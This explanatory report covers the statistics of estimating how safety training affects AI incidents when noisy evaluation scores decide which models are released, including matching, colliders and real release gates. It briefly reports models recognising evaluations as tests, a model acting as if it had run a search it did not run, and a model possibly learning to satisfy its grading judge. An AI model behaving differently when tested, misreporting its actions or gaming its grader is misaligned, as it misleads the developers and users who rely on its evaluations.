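# Estimating the effect of safety training from released and withheld AI models when noisy scores decide release

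## The comparison and the statistical ideas it needs

AI developers run safety evaluations on a candidate model before deciding whether to release it. An evaluation tests the model on a set of prompts or tasks and produces a score, with higher scores meaning safer results. Developers also give their models safety training, which is meant to make harmful behavior less frequent. The best way to find out whether this training reduces harm once the public is using a model would be an experiment that randomly assigns models to receive the training and then counts harmful events. Without such an experiment, an analyst has to compare released models with withheld ones, or models that got extra safety training with those that did not. In both comparisons, the developer sorted the models into groups by their scores, which contain error.

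Suppose a developer runs forty candidate models through a safety evaluation. It releases most of those that score well and holds back most of the rest for remedial training, which is further safety training for models that scored badly. It releases the held-back models some months later. After a year, an outsider finds 46 incidents per 100,000 conversations for the models released immediately and 54 for the remedially trained ones. The outsider concludes that remedial training does harm or, at best, has no effect.

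That doesn't follow. The developer picked the models for remedial training because they looked unsafe, and they might well have caused even more incidents without it. The same mistake can make training look better than it is. Suppose the developer permanently withholds the low scorers, and the outsider gets incident records from a small internal trial of them. The released models will probably look safer, but their safety training may not be the reason. The developer chose them for their scores, and the gap could be just as wide if all forty models had received identical training.

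### Potential outcomes and confounding

Suppose one of the forty models would cause 60 incidents per 100,000 conversations without remedial training and 50 with it. Statisticians call these two numbers the model's potential outcomes and write them Y(0) and Y(1). The effect of the training on this model is Y(1) − Y(0), or −10 incidents per 100,000 conversations. The idea of potential outcomes began with Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments in the 1920s, and Donald Rubin later extended it to studies without randomisation (*Challenges in Statistics*, 2025).

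We can observe only one of the two numbers for each model, because the developer either trains it further or doesn't. In 1986 Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Causal Inference* (2025) explains that the usual way around it is to estimate an average over many units instead of an effect for a single one. More data is missing for a model that the developer never releases, because it has no record in public use at all. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses the same gap in court data on bail decisions. A defendant in jail cannot miss a trial date, so nobody learns whether he would have missed it if released.

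The notation implicitly assumes that one unit's outcome does not depend on the treatment another unit got, as Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) explain in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*. This assumption might fail if the units compete for resources, as AI models compete for users. If remedial training makes one model refuse more requests, some people making those requests may move to another model and raise that model's count.

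The outsider's mistake is called confounding. A confounder influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome. For the forty candidates, the confounder is the safety score, which affects which models get remedial training and is correlated with the incidents they would cause anyway. The table uses invented numbers because only an invented case can show both potential outcomes. The developer's release committee relies on the scores but doesn't always follow them, since a launch date or a shortage of computing time sometimes changes its decision.

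| Observed score | Candidates | Given remedial training | Chance of remedial training | Incidents per 100,000 without it | Incidents per 100,000 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 70 | 60 |
| Lower middle | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 60 | 50 |
| Upper middle | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 50 | 40 |
| Highest | 10 | 0 | 0.0 | 40 | 30 |

Remedial training reduces every model's incidents by 10 in the table. But the twenty models that got it average (10 × 60 + 8 × 50 + 2 × 40) / 20 = 54 incidents, and the twenty that did not average (2 × 60 + 8 × 50 + 10 × 40) / 20 = 46, so the training appears to add 8 incidents when we compare the two averages.

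### Propensity scores, matching, balance and overlap

Comparing models within the same score group solves the problem in this small case. Among the lower-middle scorers, models with remedial training have 50 incidents and models without it have 60. Among the upper-middle scorers, the figures are 40 and 50. Both comparisons recover the true effect of −10.

This is called matching, which *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010) defines broadly as any method that tries to give the treated and comparison groups the same distribution of background variables. A variable is balanced when it has the same distribution in both groups. A randomised experiment balances every background variable on average, including unmeasured ones, whereas matching can use only the variables that were recorded.

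Comparing similar candidates is easy with one variable and four bands. But a real release decision might also reflect a model's size, its intended product, its cost to run and half a dozen safety scores, and then hardly any two candidates match on everything. The propensity score lets analysts compare candidates on a single number instead. It is the probability of getting the treatment given what is known beforehand, e(x) = Pr(z = 1 | x), where x is the set of background variables and z is 1 for a treated unit and 0 for an untreated one. The table lists it in the column of chances. Outside a randomised experiment nobody knows it exactly, so analysts estimate it, usually with logistic regression, a standard model for the probability of a yes-or-no event.

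Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that among units with the same propensity score, the background variables used in the score have the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups. For example, suppose twenty candidate models each have a 0.5 chance of remedial training. Eight are coding agents with middling safety scores. Twelve are chat models with somewhat better scores, but the committee holds chat models to a stricter standard. On average, four coding agents and six chat models get the training, and the same number of each do not. Both groups are therefore two-fifths coding agents, with the same distribution of safety scores. Once the propensity score is fixed, knowing a model's type or safety score doesn't help predict whether it got the training.

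Matching on the propensity score balances the groups as a whole, so a single matched pair can still contain a coding agent and a chat model. This makes the method practical because, as Rosenbaum and Rubin (2023) point out in *Propensity scores in the design of observational studies for causal effects*, a later comment on their own paper, an analyst can balance an enormous number of summaries of the background variables even when individuals cannot be closely matched on all of them. Analysts then check the balance, because an estimated propensity score may be poor. They commonly use the standardised difference, which is the gap between the two group averages in units of standard deviation. Shiba and Kawahara (2021), in *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference*, note that some researchers accept a gap below 0.1.

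Balance on the included variables is not enough to estimate the effect of the training. Rosenbaum and Rubin require two further conditions, one of which is that no omitted variable affected both the treatment and the outcome. A release committee could easily violate this condition. Suppose a tester informally told the committee about an alarming conversation, and the committee sent the model back for remedial training. If the flaw behind that conversation later causes incidents, matching on recorded scores will not remove its influence. In their 2023 comment, Rosenbaum and Rubin call control of the observed variables "a prelude to the crucial step from association to causation".

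The other condition, overlap, requires that models of every relevant kind had some chance of ending up in either group, so the propensity score must lie strictly between 0 and 1. The table does not meet this condition, because all ten of the lowest scorers got remedial training and none of the ten highest did. The estimate of −10 therefore comes only from the twenty candidates in the middle. If remedial training did much more for the worst models, or nothing for them, the matched comparison would not show it. A regression fitted to all forty would produce an estimate for the outer bands, but it would be a guess made by extending the pattern of the middle ones. Matching at least reveals the lack of overlap, though as Shiba and Kawahara stress, dropping the unmatched units changes the population that the estimate describes.

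### Scores that contain error

The table treats a safety score as a plain fact about a model. Run the same evaluation again, though, and the score will usually move, since models vary their answers and graders make mistakes, among other causes. In classical test theory, the standard account of exam results, the equation is

W = X + error.

W is the observed score, the result a model got. X is the true score, the average it would get if the same evaluation were repeated endlessly. The error is the difference, W − X, and it averages out to zero. If a model's true score is 70 and it gets 64, the error is −6.

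A "true" score describes only how a model behaves on the test. A model that recognises a test and behaves well every time has a high true score on it, whatever the model does elsewhere. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked a model to tell evaluations from ordinary traffic in records of GPT-5.2 at work. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of the records from real use. Repeating a test, however many times, would not close any gap between a model's behaviour on the test and its behaviour in real use.

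Reliability measures how much of the spread in observed scores is real. It is the share of their variance that comes from differences in true scores, and it runs from 0, where the scores are pure noise, to 1, where they contain no error. With error that is unrelated to the true score, the formula is

reliability = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(error)).

From here on, this report uses one running example. Across candidates, true scores have mean 0 and variance 1 before any training effect. The error also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the true score, so observed scores have variance 2 and the reliability is 1/2. Where a calculation depends on the shape of the distributions, true scores and errors are both normal. A reliability of 1/2 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is not an estimate for any actual evaluation.

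With a reliability of 0.5, half of a candidate's distance from the mean is luck on average, so a candidate with an observed score of 2 has an expected true score of only 1. If a developer has forty candidates and releases those that score above the mean of 0, the released models average 1.13 in observed score and 0.56 in true score, while the withheld models average −1.13 and −0.56. About five models with above-average true scores are withheld, and about five with below-average true scores are released. The released models are still safer as a group, by an average of 1.13 points of true score, even before any remedial training.

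If the developer retests the low-scoring models without changing them, their average rises from −1.13 to −0.56, because the bad luck that helped put them below the line does not carry over to the second test. A developer that had given them remedial training between the tests could easily attribute the whole rise to the training.

The same error is of some use to the analyst because it puts models with the same true score, X, in both the released and withheld groups. A candidate with a true score of 0.5, for example, has a 69% chance of scoring above the line at 0 and a 31% chance of scoring below it. The groups therefore overlap in X, even though a strict line leaves no overlap in the observed score, W.

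Gates with more tests also make errors in both directions. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculates what happens when 500 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from a round of training runs) face twelve tests and only ten checkpoints meet the standard. Each test passes a flawed checkpoint 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time. If a checkpoint must pass all twelve tests, and the tests tend to err together (a correlation of 0.4 in the underlying scores), the gate lets through about seven of the good checkpoints and about four flawed ones, so more than a third of the released models are flawed. These results are calculated rather than observed in a real pipeline, but the inputs are not outlandish.

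It is then not obvious whether an analyst should match on the noisy score W or on X, the hidden quantity it measures. Nguyen and Stuart (2019), in *Propensity score analysis with latent covariates*, show that when the real confounder is hidden, balancing a noisy measure of it often leaves the confounder itself unbalanced. They exclude cases where the measurement itself drove the decision, as when a school acts on a teacher's rating of a child. A release decision closely resembles those cases, because the committee saw W but not X.

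### The research so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to match released AI models with withheld ones. The closest work on outcomes is by Williams and colleagues, who predicted how often GPT-5-series models would misbehave in ChatGPT and then measured the rates in real use, drawing on about 1.3 million conversations. Predicted and measured rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but some predictions were far off. For example, they predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search in 1.7 cases per 100,000, and found 35.2. The study has no comparison group of withheld models, because rates in real use exist only for models that the company released.

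*IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, ranked five models by the intensity of their safety training and correlated that ranking with a gap in the models' answers to clinical questions. The correlation was 0.10, which tells us almost nothing, because with five models only a correlation above 0.90 would have been statistically significant.

In the closest statistical work, *Propensity score adjustment when errors in achievement measures inform treatment assignment*, Wasserman, Hansen and Elliott (2026) study programmes that schools enter partly because of noisy average test scores. Deciding whether to release a model raises the same problem, except that the scores are averaged over prompts instead of pupils.

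## Choosing which effect to estimate

An analyst who compares released models with withheld ones may want to estimate the effect of releasing a model, the effect of safety training before evaluation, or the effect of remedial training on models that scored badly. The safety score has a different role in each case, so an adjustment that removes bias from one estimate can distort another.

Statisticians distinguish such cases with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. An analyst cannot work out the arrows from the data alone. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (2023) illustrates this with four simulated data sets, each containing a treatment, an outcome and a third variable. In two of them, the third variable has about the same correlation with the outcome, 0.8. Yet the analyst should adjust for it only in the data set where it is a confounder,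 because in the other it is a result of the treatment. An analyst using a safety score therefore first needs to know whether the developer measured it before or after the treatment.

### The effect of releasing a model

If the treatment is release itself, the main line of the diagram is

true score → observed score → release → public use → incidents.

Another arrow runs directly from the true score to incidents, because a safer model causes fewer incidents once people use it. Safety training appears only at the far left, as one of several causes of the true score.

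Suppose a released model has 20 million conversations and causes 50 incidents per 100,000, or 10,000 in total. If the developer had withheld it, there would have been none. Comparing the two counts would show some incidents against none whether the safety training was excellent or useless. Comparing rates instead doesn't help, because the withheld model's rate is zero divided by zero. An analyst has to estimate that rate another way, such as by simulation. Williams and colleagues, for example, had an unreleased model write the next reply in real conversations that users had with an earlier model.

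A regulator might well want to know the effect of release, which depends on what people would have used instead of the new model. If the same conversations had gone to an older model with 60 incidents per 100,000, there would have been 12,000 incidents instead of 10,000, so the release would have prevented 2,000.

A developer may withhold a model for reasons other than poor safety training, so release is not a reliable sign of better training. Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. It later reported that Mythos 5, the model behind the generally available Claude Fable 5, did slightly worse than the withheld Mythos Preview in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior fits what its developer intends.

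A model can also be released in more than one form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations with identical weights, and so the same training. The general public gets Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users get Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. Any difference in their incident rates would have to come from the safeguards or the users.

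### The effect of safety training before the evaluation

Now let the treatment be safety training that a model receives before anyone scores it. The diagram becomes

safety training → true score → observed score → release,

again with an arrow from the true score to incidents. Two more causes feed in from the side. The model's other qualities, such as its size and the data it learned from, affect the true score, and measurement error affects the observed score.

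In this diagram, the treatment affects the true score, which in turn affects the outcome, so the true score is a mediator. The observed score is a noisy measurement of the true score, so both scores come after the treatment. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only units that share some value of it, and matching and dropping units are both ways to do this. The usual rule of thumb is to avoid conditioning on anything that comes after the treatment when estimating its average effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces this rule to William Cochran in 1957 and Paul Rosenbaum in 1984.

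The damage from selecting or matching on scores is easiest to see when safety training is assigned at random. Suppose a developer tosses a coin for each candidate to decide whether it gets safety training, then scores them all. In the running example, suppose the training adds exactly 1 to a model's true score. Untrained candidates then average 0 and trained candidates average 1, so comparing all candidates gives the correct effect of 1 without any adjustment. But an analyst may still be tempted to look only at released models, because those have public records, or to match on the safety score, because that seems careful.

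### Comparing only the released models

Let the developer release every candidate with an observed score above 1. For a group whose true scores average m, with a variance of 1, the released members have an average true score of

m + (1 / sd(W)) × h((1 − m) / sd(W)).

Here sd(W) is the standard deviation of observed scores within the group. The function h(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z divided by the area under the curve to the right of z.

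If the score contains no error, sd(W) is 1. Released untrained models average h(1) = 1.525, and released trained models average 1 + h(0) = 1.798. The apparent effect is 0.27, about a quarter of the real effect.

With the running example's error variance of 1, sd(W) is √2, or about 1.414. The untrained average is 0.707 × h(0.707) = 0.916 and the trained average is 1 + 0.707 × h(0) = 1.564, for an apparent effect of 0.65. More error brings the answer closer still to the truth:

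| Error variance | Reliability | Untrained models released | Trained models released | Average true score, released untrained | Average true score, released trained | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16% | 50% | 1.525 | 1.798 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 24% | 50% | 0.916 | 1.564 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 31% | 50% | 0.571 | 1.399 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 38% | 50% | 0.319 | 1.252 | 0.93 |

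Suppose 100 untrained and 100 trained candidates are scored without error. Sixteen of the untrained candidates pass the release threshold, with an average true score of 1.53. Fifty of the trained candidates pass. About sixteen of those would have passed anyway, and training raised their average from 1.53 to 2.53. The other thirty-four passed only because of training, which raised their average from 0.46 to 1.46. Including these thirty-four lowers the average for released trained models to 1.80, so released trained models score only 0.27 higher on average than released untrained ones, even though training raised the average by 1 in both groups of trained models. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes the same effect in medicine, where a treatment that improves survival keeps more weak patients alive, so the treated survivors are frailer on average than the untreated survivors.

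In a causal diagram, the score is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Both training and the model's other qualities raise the score. Training is unrelated to those qualities in the full set of candidates, because a coin flip determined which models were trained. Among models that passed, the two are related, because a model that passed without training was probably good to begin with. *D-separation for applied researchers* (2025) uses the example of height, which depends on both sex and childhood nutrition. Among tall people, a woman is more likely than a man to have been well nourished. Selecting basketball players also links sex to nutrition, because height affects who plays basketball. In the same way, selecting released models links training to the models' other qualities when release depends on the score.

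Assigning safety training at random does not prevent selection bias, because the selection happens after assignment. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) notes that in randomised trials generally, treatment and outcome can be associated among the selected units even if the treatment has no effect on any unit. Labour economists face a similar problem when they estimate the effect of education on wages. As *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) notes, using data only on employed people conditions on employment, which education affects. This selection biases the estimate just as controlling for employment in a regression would.

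A noisier gate does less harm here because luck admits weak models from both groups but changes the untrained group more. Without error, an untrained model has to be very good to pass, but with error a fairly ordinary one can pass by luck. The average for released untrained models therefore drops from 1.53 to 0.92, while the trained average drops only from 1.80 to 1.56. The difference between the two averages grows from 0.27 to 0.64, closer to the whole effect of 1. In the limit, the gate is a coin toss, the released models are a random sample of each group, and the difference equals the whole effect. However, noise helps the analyst only by making the gate worse at selecting which models the public gets.

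The apparent effect also depends on the cut-off. With an error-free score, it is 0.77 when the cut-off is −1, which most candidates pass, and 0.09 when the cut-off is 3. Outsiders can therefore learn least about training from the models released by developers with strict and accurate gates.

In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) dispute a common belief among epidemiologists that selection into a study distorts averages but leaves associations largely intact. In the example above, selection removes between a third and three quarters of the association when reliability is at a realistic level or higher.

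One could estimate the effect only for models that would be released whether or not they were trained. Their average effect is exactly 1 here, but nobody can identify them. The developer saw each trained model only with training, so one that passed may belong to the sixteen or to the thirty-four. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin analysed such groups in 2002, defining each by what would happen to its members under either treatment. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* proposes a newer method that doesn't require measuring the other causes that selection and outcome share. It does require the mechanism by which treatment affects selection to be independent of the mechanisms involving those other causes. A cut-off on a single score probably violates this requirement, because whether training raises a model above the cut-off depends on how far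 below it the model started.

### Matching on a score taken after training

Comparing trained and untrained models with the same observed score can also mislead, because their expected true scores differ if their group averages differ. In classical test theory, the expected true score of a model with observed score w is its group's average plus r times the difference between w and that average, where r is the reliability.

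- Untrained: 0 + r(w − 0) = rw
- Trained: 1 + r(w − 1) = rw + (1 − r)

The difference is 1 − r, which doesn't depend on w, so the matched comparison gives the same estimate at every score. With a reliability of 1/2, that estimate is 0.5, half the true effect.

For example, a trained model and an untrained model might both score 1. The trained model's score equals its group's average, so luck added nothing on average, and its expected true score is 1. The untrained model scored above its group's average, and half of that lead is probably luck, so its expected true score is 0.5. The matched pair's expected true scores differ by 0.5 only because the untrained model was luckier.

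If the analyst could match on the true score, even that remainder would disappear. An untrained model with a true score of 1 reached it through its other qualities, while a trained model with the same true score would have had 0 without the training. The analyst would be pairing each trained model with an untrained one whose other qualities make up for the missing training, and so would find no difference between them. The more reliable the score, the more of the effect is removed by matching on it. Measuring the score more accurately before matching therefore makes the estimate worse, although it would improve the estimate if the score were a confounder.

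Matching released models on the observed score does not correct the released-only comparison either. Release depends only on that score, so the formula still applies to released models, and matching lowers the apparent effect from 0.65 to 0.5. With an error-free score, matching lowers it from 0.27 to zero.

Epidemiologists see this kind of remainder when they try to split an effect into a part that runs through a mediator and a part that does not. *Causation, mediation and explanation* warns that misclassifying the mediator can shrink the mediated part and inflate the other. In simulations for *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, random error in a continuous mediator likewise led conventional methods to underestimate the mediated part. In the AI example, training works entirely through the true score, and the 0.5 is left over because the observed score measures the true score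 badly. An analyst could mistake the 0.5 for a benefit of training that the safety test failed to pick up.

So far the outcome has been the true score, but incidents depend on behavior in deployment, which training may change by a different amount. Suppose that differences between models before training carry over fully from the test to deployment, but that training adds 1 to the true score and only d to safety in deployment. Matching on the observed score then gives d − r, where r is the reliability, and matching on the true score gives d − 1. If d is 0.4 and r is 1/2, these estimates are −0.1 and −0.6, so both would suggest that training does harm even though it improves safety in deployment by 0.4.

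Such a gap is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behavior. Williams and colleagues studied types of misbehavior whose rate in ChatGPT changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's standard tests for disallowed content, built from prompts that earlier models had failed on, predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the researchers' simulations on the same categories. A test can get the direction wrong for reasons other than training, so these results don't measure d, but they give little reason to assume that d equals the gain on the test.

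### Kinds and amounts of training

The examples above compare models that had safety training with models that had none. An analyst is unlikely to find the second group in public use, because almost every model near the frontier of AI ability gets some. For instance, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes safety training to reduce the potential for abuse. Models without safety training exist inside companies. Anthropic makes a "helpful-only" version during training and has outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Such pairs are well suited to measuring how safety training affects test scores, but they can't show how it affects public incidents.

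The remaining option is to compare different kinds or amounts of training. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which was trained with new safety techniques, resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI says Astra can find unknown security flaws without step-by-step guidance, and the company strengthened its protections against harmful use at the same time. If Astra caused fewer incidents than Sol, the new training would be only one possible reason.

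Amounts of training are also awkward to use, because more training does not always make a model safer. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3, from the base model through its later stages of training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. In the branch meant for ordinary instructions, the rate fell to 3.0% after the model learned to imitate example answers. The rate rose after the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and it was 3.9% after a final stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward). On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rates were 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after imitation and 9.8% after reinforcement learning.

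These stages serve several purposes besides safety, so the figures do not isolate safety training, but they show how much the estimated effect depends on the comparison. The full sequence cuts unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench by 35 percentage points relative to the base model, while the rest of the sequence adds nearly one point relative to the model after its first stage. An analyst who writes "the effect of safety training" without naming the alternative could mean either. Effects between two well-trained models will often be small, and the biases above shrink them further. If extra training adds 0.2 to the true score, matching on an observed score with a reliability of 1/2 gives an estimate of 0.1.

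Large comparisons across developers cover many kinds of training at once, but they may include only released models. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, to 72 language models, each acting as the controller of a simulated hospital robot. The models broke medical ethics in 54.4% of cases on average, with individual rates from 6.3% to 98.1%. Nakao and Takemoto reached 26 of the models through their developers' public interfaces and downloaded the weights of the other 46, so all 72 had already passed whatever gate their developers used.

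The data set records each model's family, release date and, for downloadable models, size, but it has no variable for safety training. In a regression on 45 of the downloadable models, larger and newer models had lower violation rates, and family made no detectable further difference. Nakao and Takemoto take this as a hint that size and recency explain the gaps between families better than family-specific training does, though they caution that the regression had only four families. Selection is another reason for caution, because a developer with weak safety training that releases only its best candidates can look much like one with strong training that releases nearly everything. How much selection matters here is hard to judge. The data set includes models with violation rates above 90%, so at least some developers did not screen strictly for this sort of behavior, and looser screening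 distorts the comparison less.

The study also compared fourteen medical models with the general-purpose models they were adapted from. Seven of the fourteen had lower violation rates than their originals, and the average difference of 3.4 percentage points was well within what chance could produce. This comparison is better suited to estimating a training effect, because the models in each pair share a starting point. But the extra training was in medicine, and makers may not have published medical versions that performed badly.

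### The effect of remedial training

Remedial training comes after a score and because of it. The diagram now has two routes leading away from the true score:

true score → first observed score → remedial training → incidents

true score → incidents

The score is a confounder here, as it was for the forty candidates, so matching on it is right. Take two candidates with a first score of −1, each with an expected true score of −0.5. The release committee sends one for remedial training and would have sent the other, but computing time ran short. If the training adds 1, their expected true scores are now 0.5 and −0.5, and the matched comparison recovers the full effect. (Whether to match on the observed score or on an estimate of the true score behind it is a separate decision.)

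This question resembles the one Wasserman and colleagues faced in studying school programmes. Texas pays for additional school days to limit what pupils forget over the summer, and local agencies may require a school to join after certain groups of its pupils score poorly. The analysis assumes that, among schools with the same observed scores, group sizes and other recorded characteristics, no omitted variable affected both treatment and outcome. For AI models, that assumption would hold if a shortage of computing time determined which models were treated, but not if a tester's private misgivings did.

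A model that has been through remedial training usually has a second score from a retest, which the training affects. Among models with the same first score, the true score has a variance of 1/2 and the retest adds an error variance of 1, so the second score's reliability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3. If the analyst matches on both scores, the estimate therefore falls from 1 to 2/3.

Developers tend to publish the later score. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) mentions evaluations throughout training but gives results for the final deployed checkpoint unless it says otherwise, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does much the same. So an outsider who matches models on published scores is probably using the wrong scores.

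The retest can also reintroduce selection, this time making the training look more effective than it is. Among the earlier candidates with a first score of −1, suppose the developer releases remedially trained models only if they score above 0 on the retest, but releases a few untrained ones without a retest to meet a deadline. About two thirds of the trained models pass, with an average true score of 0.73, while the released untrained models still average −0.5. The apparent effect is 1.23 instead of 1 because the trained models that failed the retest, which have lower true scores on average, are missing from the data.

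The outcome needs the same care. Latif and colleagues gave VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, what amounts to remedial training on just 30 distinct prompts, and its measured rate of unsafe output fell. But the same AI judge graded the answers in training and in the evaluation, so the model may partly have learned to give answers that this judge scores well. Latif and colleagues leave open whether an independent judge would measure the same improvement. To estimate the effect on harm, an analyst should count incidents, or at least use a test that played no part in the training.

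Finally, a developer can respond to a bad score with something other than training. When Mythos 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by changing claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and left changes to the training for future releases. An analyst who classified such a model as having "no remedial training" would be comparing training with a new system prompt, and an estimated effect near zero might mean only that both had worked.

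## Finding out how release decisions used the scores

The release committee in the forty-candidate example uses one safety score and departs from it only for reasons such as a launch date or a shortage of computing time. Real committees may work differently. Before adjusting for a score, an analyst has to find out whether the committee used it, which checkpoint it came from, and whether a numerical rule or a group's judgment determined release. The analyst also needs to know what other evidence the committee had, and whether the developer retrained and retested failed models.

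The ideal source would be a log of every release decision, recording the date, the checkpoint, the scores at the time, who decided and why, and what the developer did with the model next. Anthropic and OpenAI instead publish policies and system cards, which contain only some of this information. A much smaller project has published more of its release rule than either company.

### A gate with published numbers

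*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes the release gate for an AI marketing assistant still in development. Whenever the developers merged new code, an automated system tested the new build with a bank of questions and computed five measures. A build had to pass at least 95% of its safety tests, which included harmful requests and attempts to hijack the assistant with planted instructions. It also had to complete 80% of its tasks, keep track of the context in 90% of multi-turn research conversations, cite sources in 80% of the answers that needed them, and deliver 95% of its responses within 15 seconds.

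Under the published rule, the gate promoted any build that met all five targets and rejected any build that fell below a critical line, set at 70% of the target. For safety, that line was a pass rate of 66.5%. Engineers decided the cases in between. With 40 safety tests, for example, 38 passes would meet the target, 26 or fewer would get the build rejected, and anything from 27 to 37 would leave the decision to the engineers.

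In 38 runs the gate rejected two builds, both for missing citations. Maiorano found that the gate would have promoted both without the citation target, so their safety scores must have been above 95%. An analyst who matched accepted and rejected builds on the safety score, because of its name and published threshold, would be adjusting for a score that played no part in either rejection.

The test also changed as the bank grew from 59 to 133 scenarios. The developers added new scenarios partly in response to failed builds, so a score of 95% in the last week was not equivalent to 95% in the first. A build is also a version of the whole application, which engineers can often repair without training any model, so a rejected build that later passes has not necessarily had remedial training.

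### Which score counted

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8 and contains nothing like a 95% rule. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. It describes the thresholds in words. For instance, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Test scores can't be converted into that cost ratio.

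OpenAI works in much the same way. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), it does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model might have met the material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 more recent software flaws and had experts assess the model's work against a well-defended browser and operating system. OpenAI based its decision on all of this evidence. Matching models on the public benchmark would therefore mean relying on a score that OpenAI didn't trust on its own.

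These scores measure capability, so a higher score means more danger. Safety training is one of the safeguards that might then make a capable model fit to release. An analyst who has only safety scores may therefore lack the variable that triggered the decision. The outcome is also a poor match for the two frameworks, which deal with the most severe harms. Anthropic says it addresses other concerns elsewhere, for example in its usage policy. Most incidents in 100,000 ordinary conversations are presumably more everyday, and neither framework sets a release rule for those.

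The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that OpenAI used to assess each capability level from "additional informational assessments", so an outsider can at least tell which capability tests were meant to count. It is harder to tell what role the safety tests played. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it tests for unsafe answers with the outer safeguards switched off, to ensure that the model's underlying behavior meets the company's "safety bar", but it doesn't give a figure for the bar there.

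### Which checkpoint earned it

Even a score published at launch can change after the decision it informed. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and that graders and data sets change over time. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the test incorrectly. Readers who want to know how safe a model is should use the newer score, but an analyst reconstructing the release decision needs the older one, errors included, because the committee acted on it.

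The difference can be large. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and published the dates. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers got access on October 26 and sent preliminary findings on October 30. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one benchmark of biological misuse. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and the updated variant refused every request. The public release followed on November 17. (Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout.)

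The same product has almost the worst possible score on this benchmark or the best, depending on the date. A reader of the final results would see only the perfect score, although OpenAI acted on the early one. The public might never have learned about the early score if an outside tester hadn't published its timetable. The treatment is also unclear, because the report doesn't specify what OpenAI changed. SecureBio describes the variants as sharing one underlying checkpoint and differing in their safeguards, which suggests that OpenAI did not retrain the model.

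### Who decided, and what else they knew

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They consider test results along with "other evidence", and they have to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. They may also argue that a model adds little to the danger that rival models already pose. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

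The argument about rivals implies that Anthropic could release one model and withhold another with the same scores if a competitor launched a product between the two decisions. This might help the analyst compare models that are otherwise alike, because a competitor's launch date gives no information about how safe Anthropic's model is. But a rival product can also draw away users, perhaps the riskier ones, and then the launch affects the incident count too.

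OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee of leaders from across the company. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes evidence about a model's alignment from fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors deliberately put the model's alignment under stress. Only the fixed tests produce the kind of score that this analysis has assumed so far.

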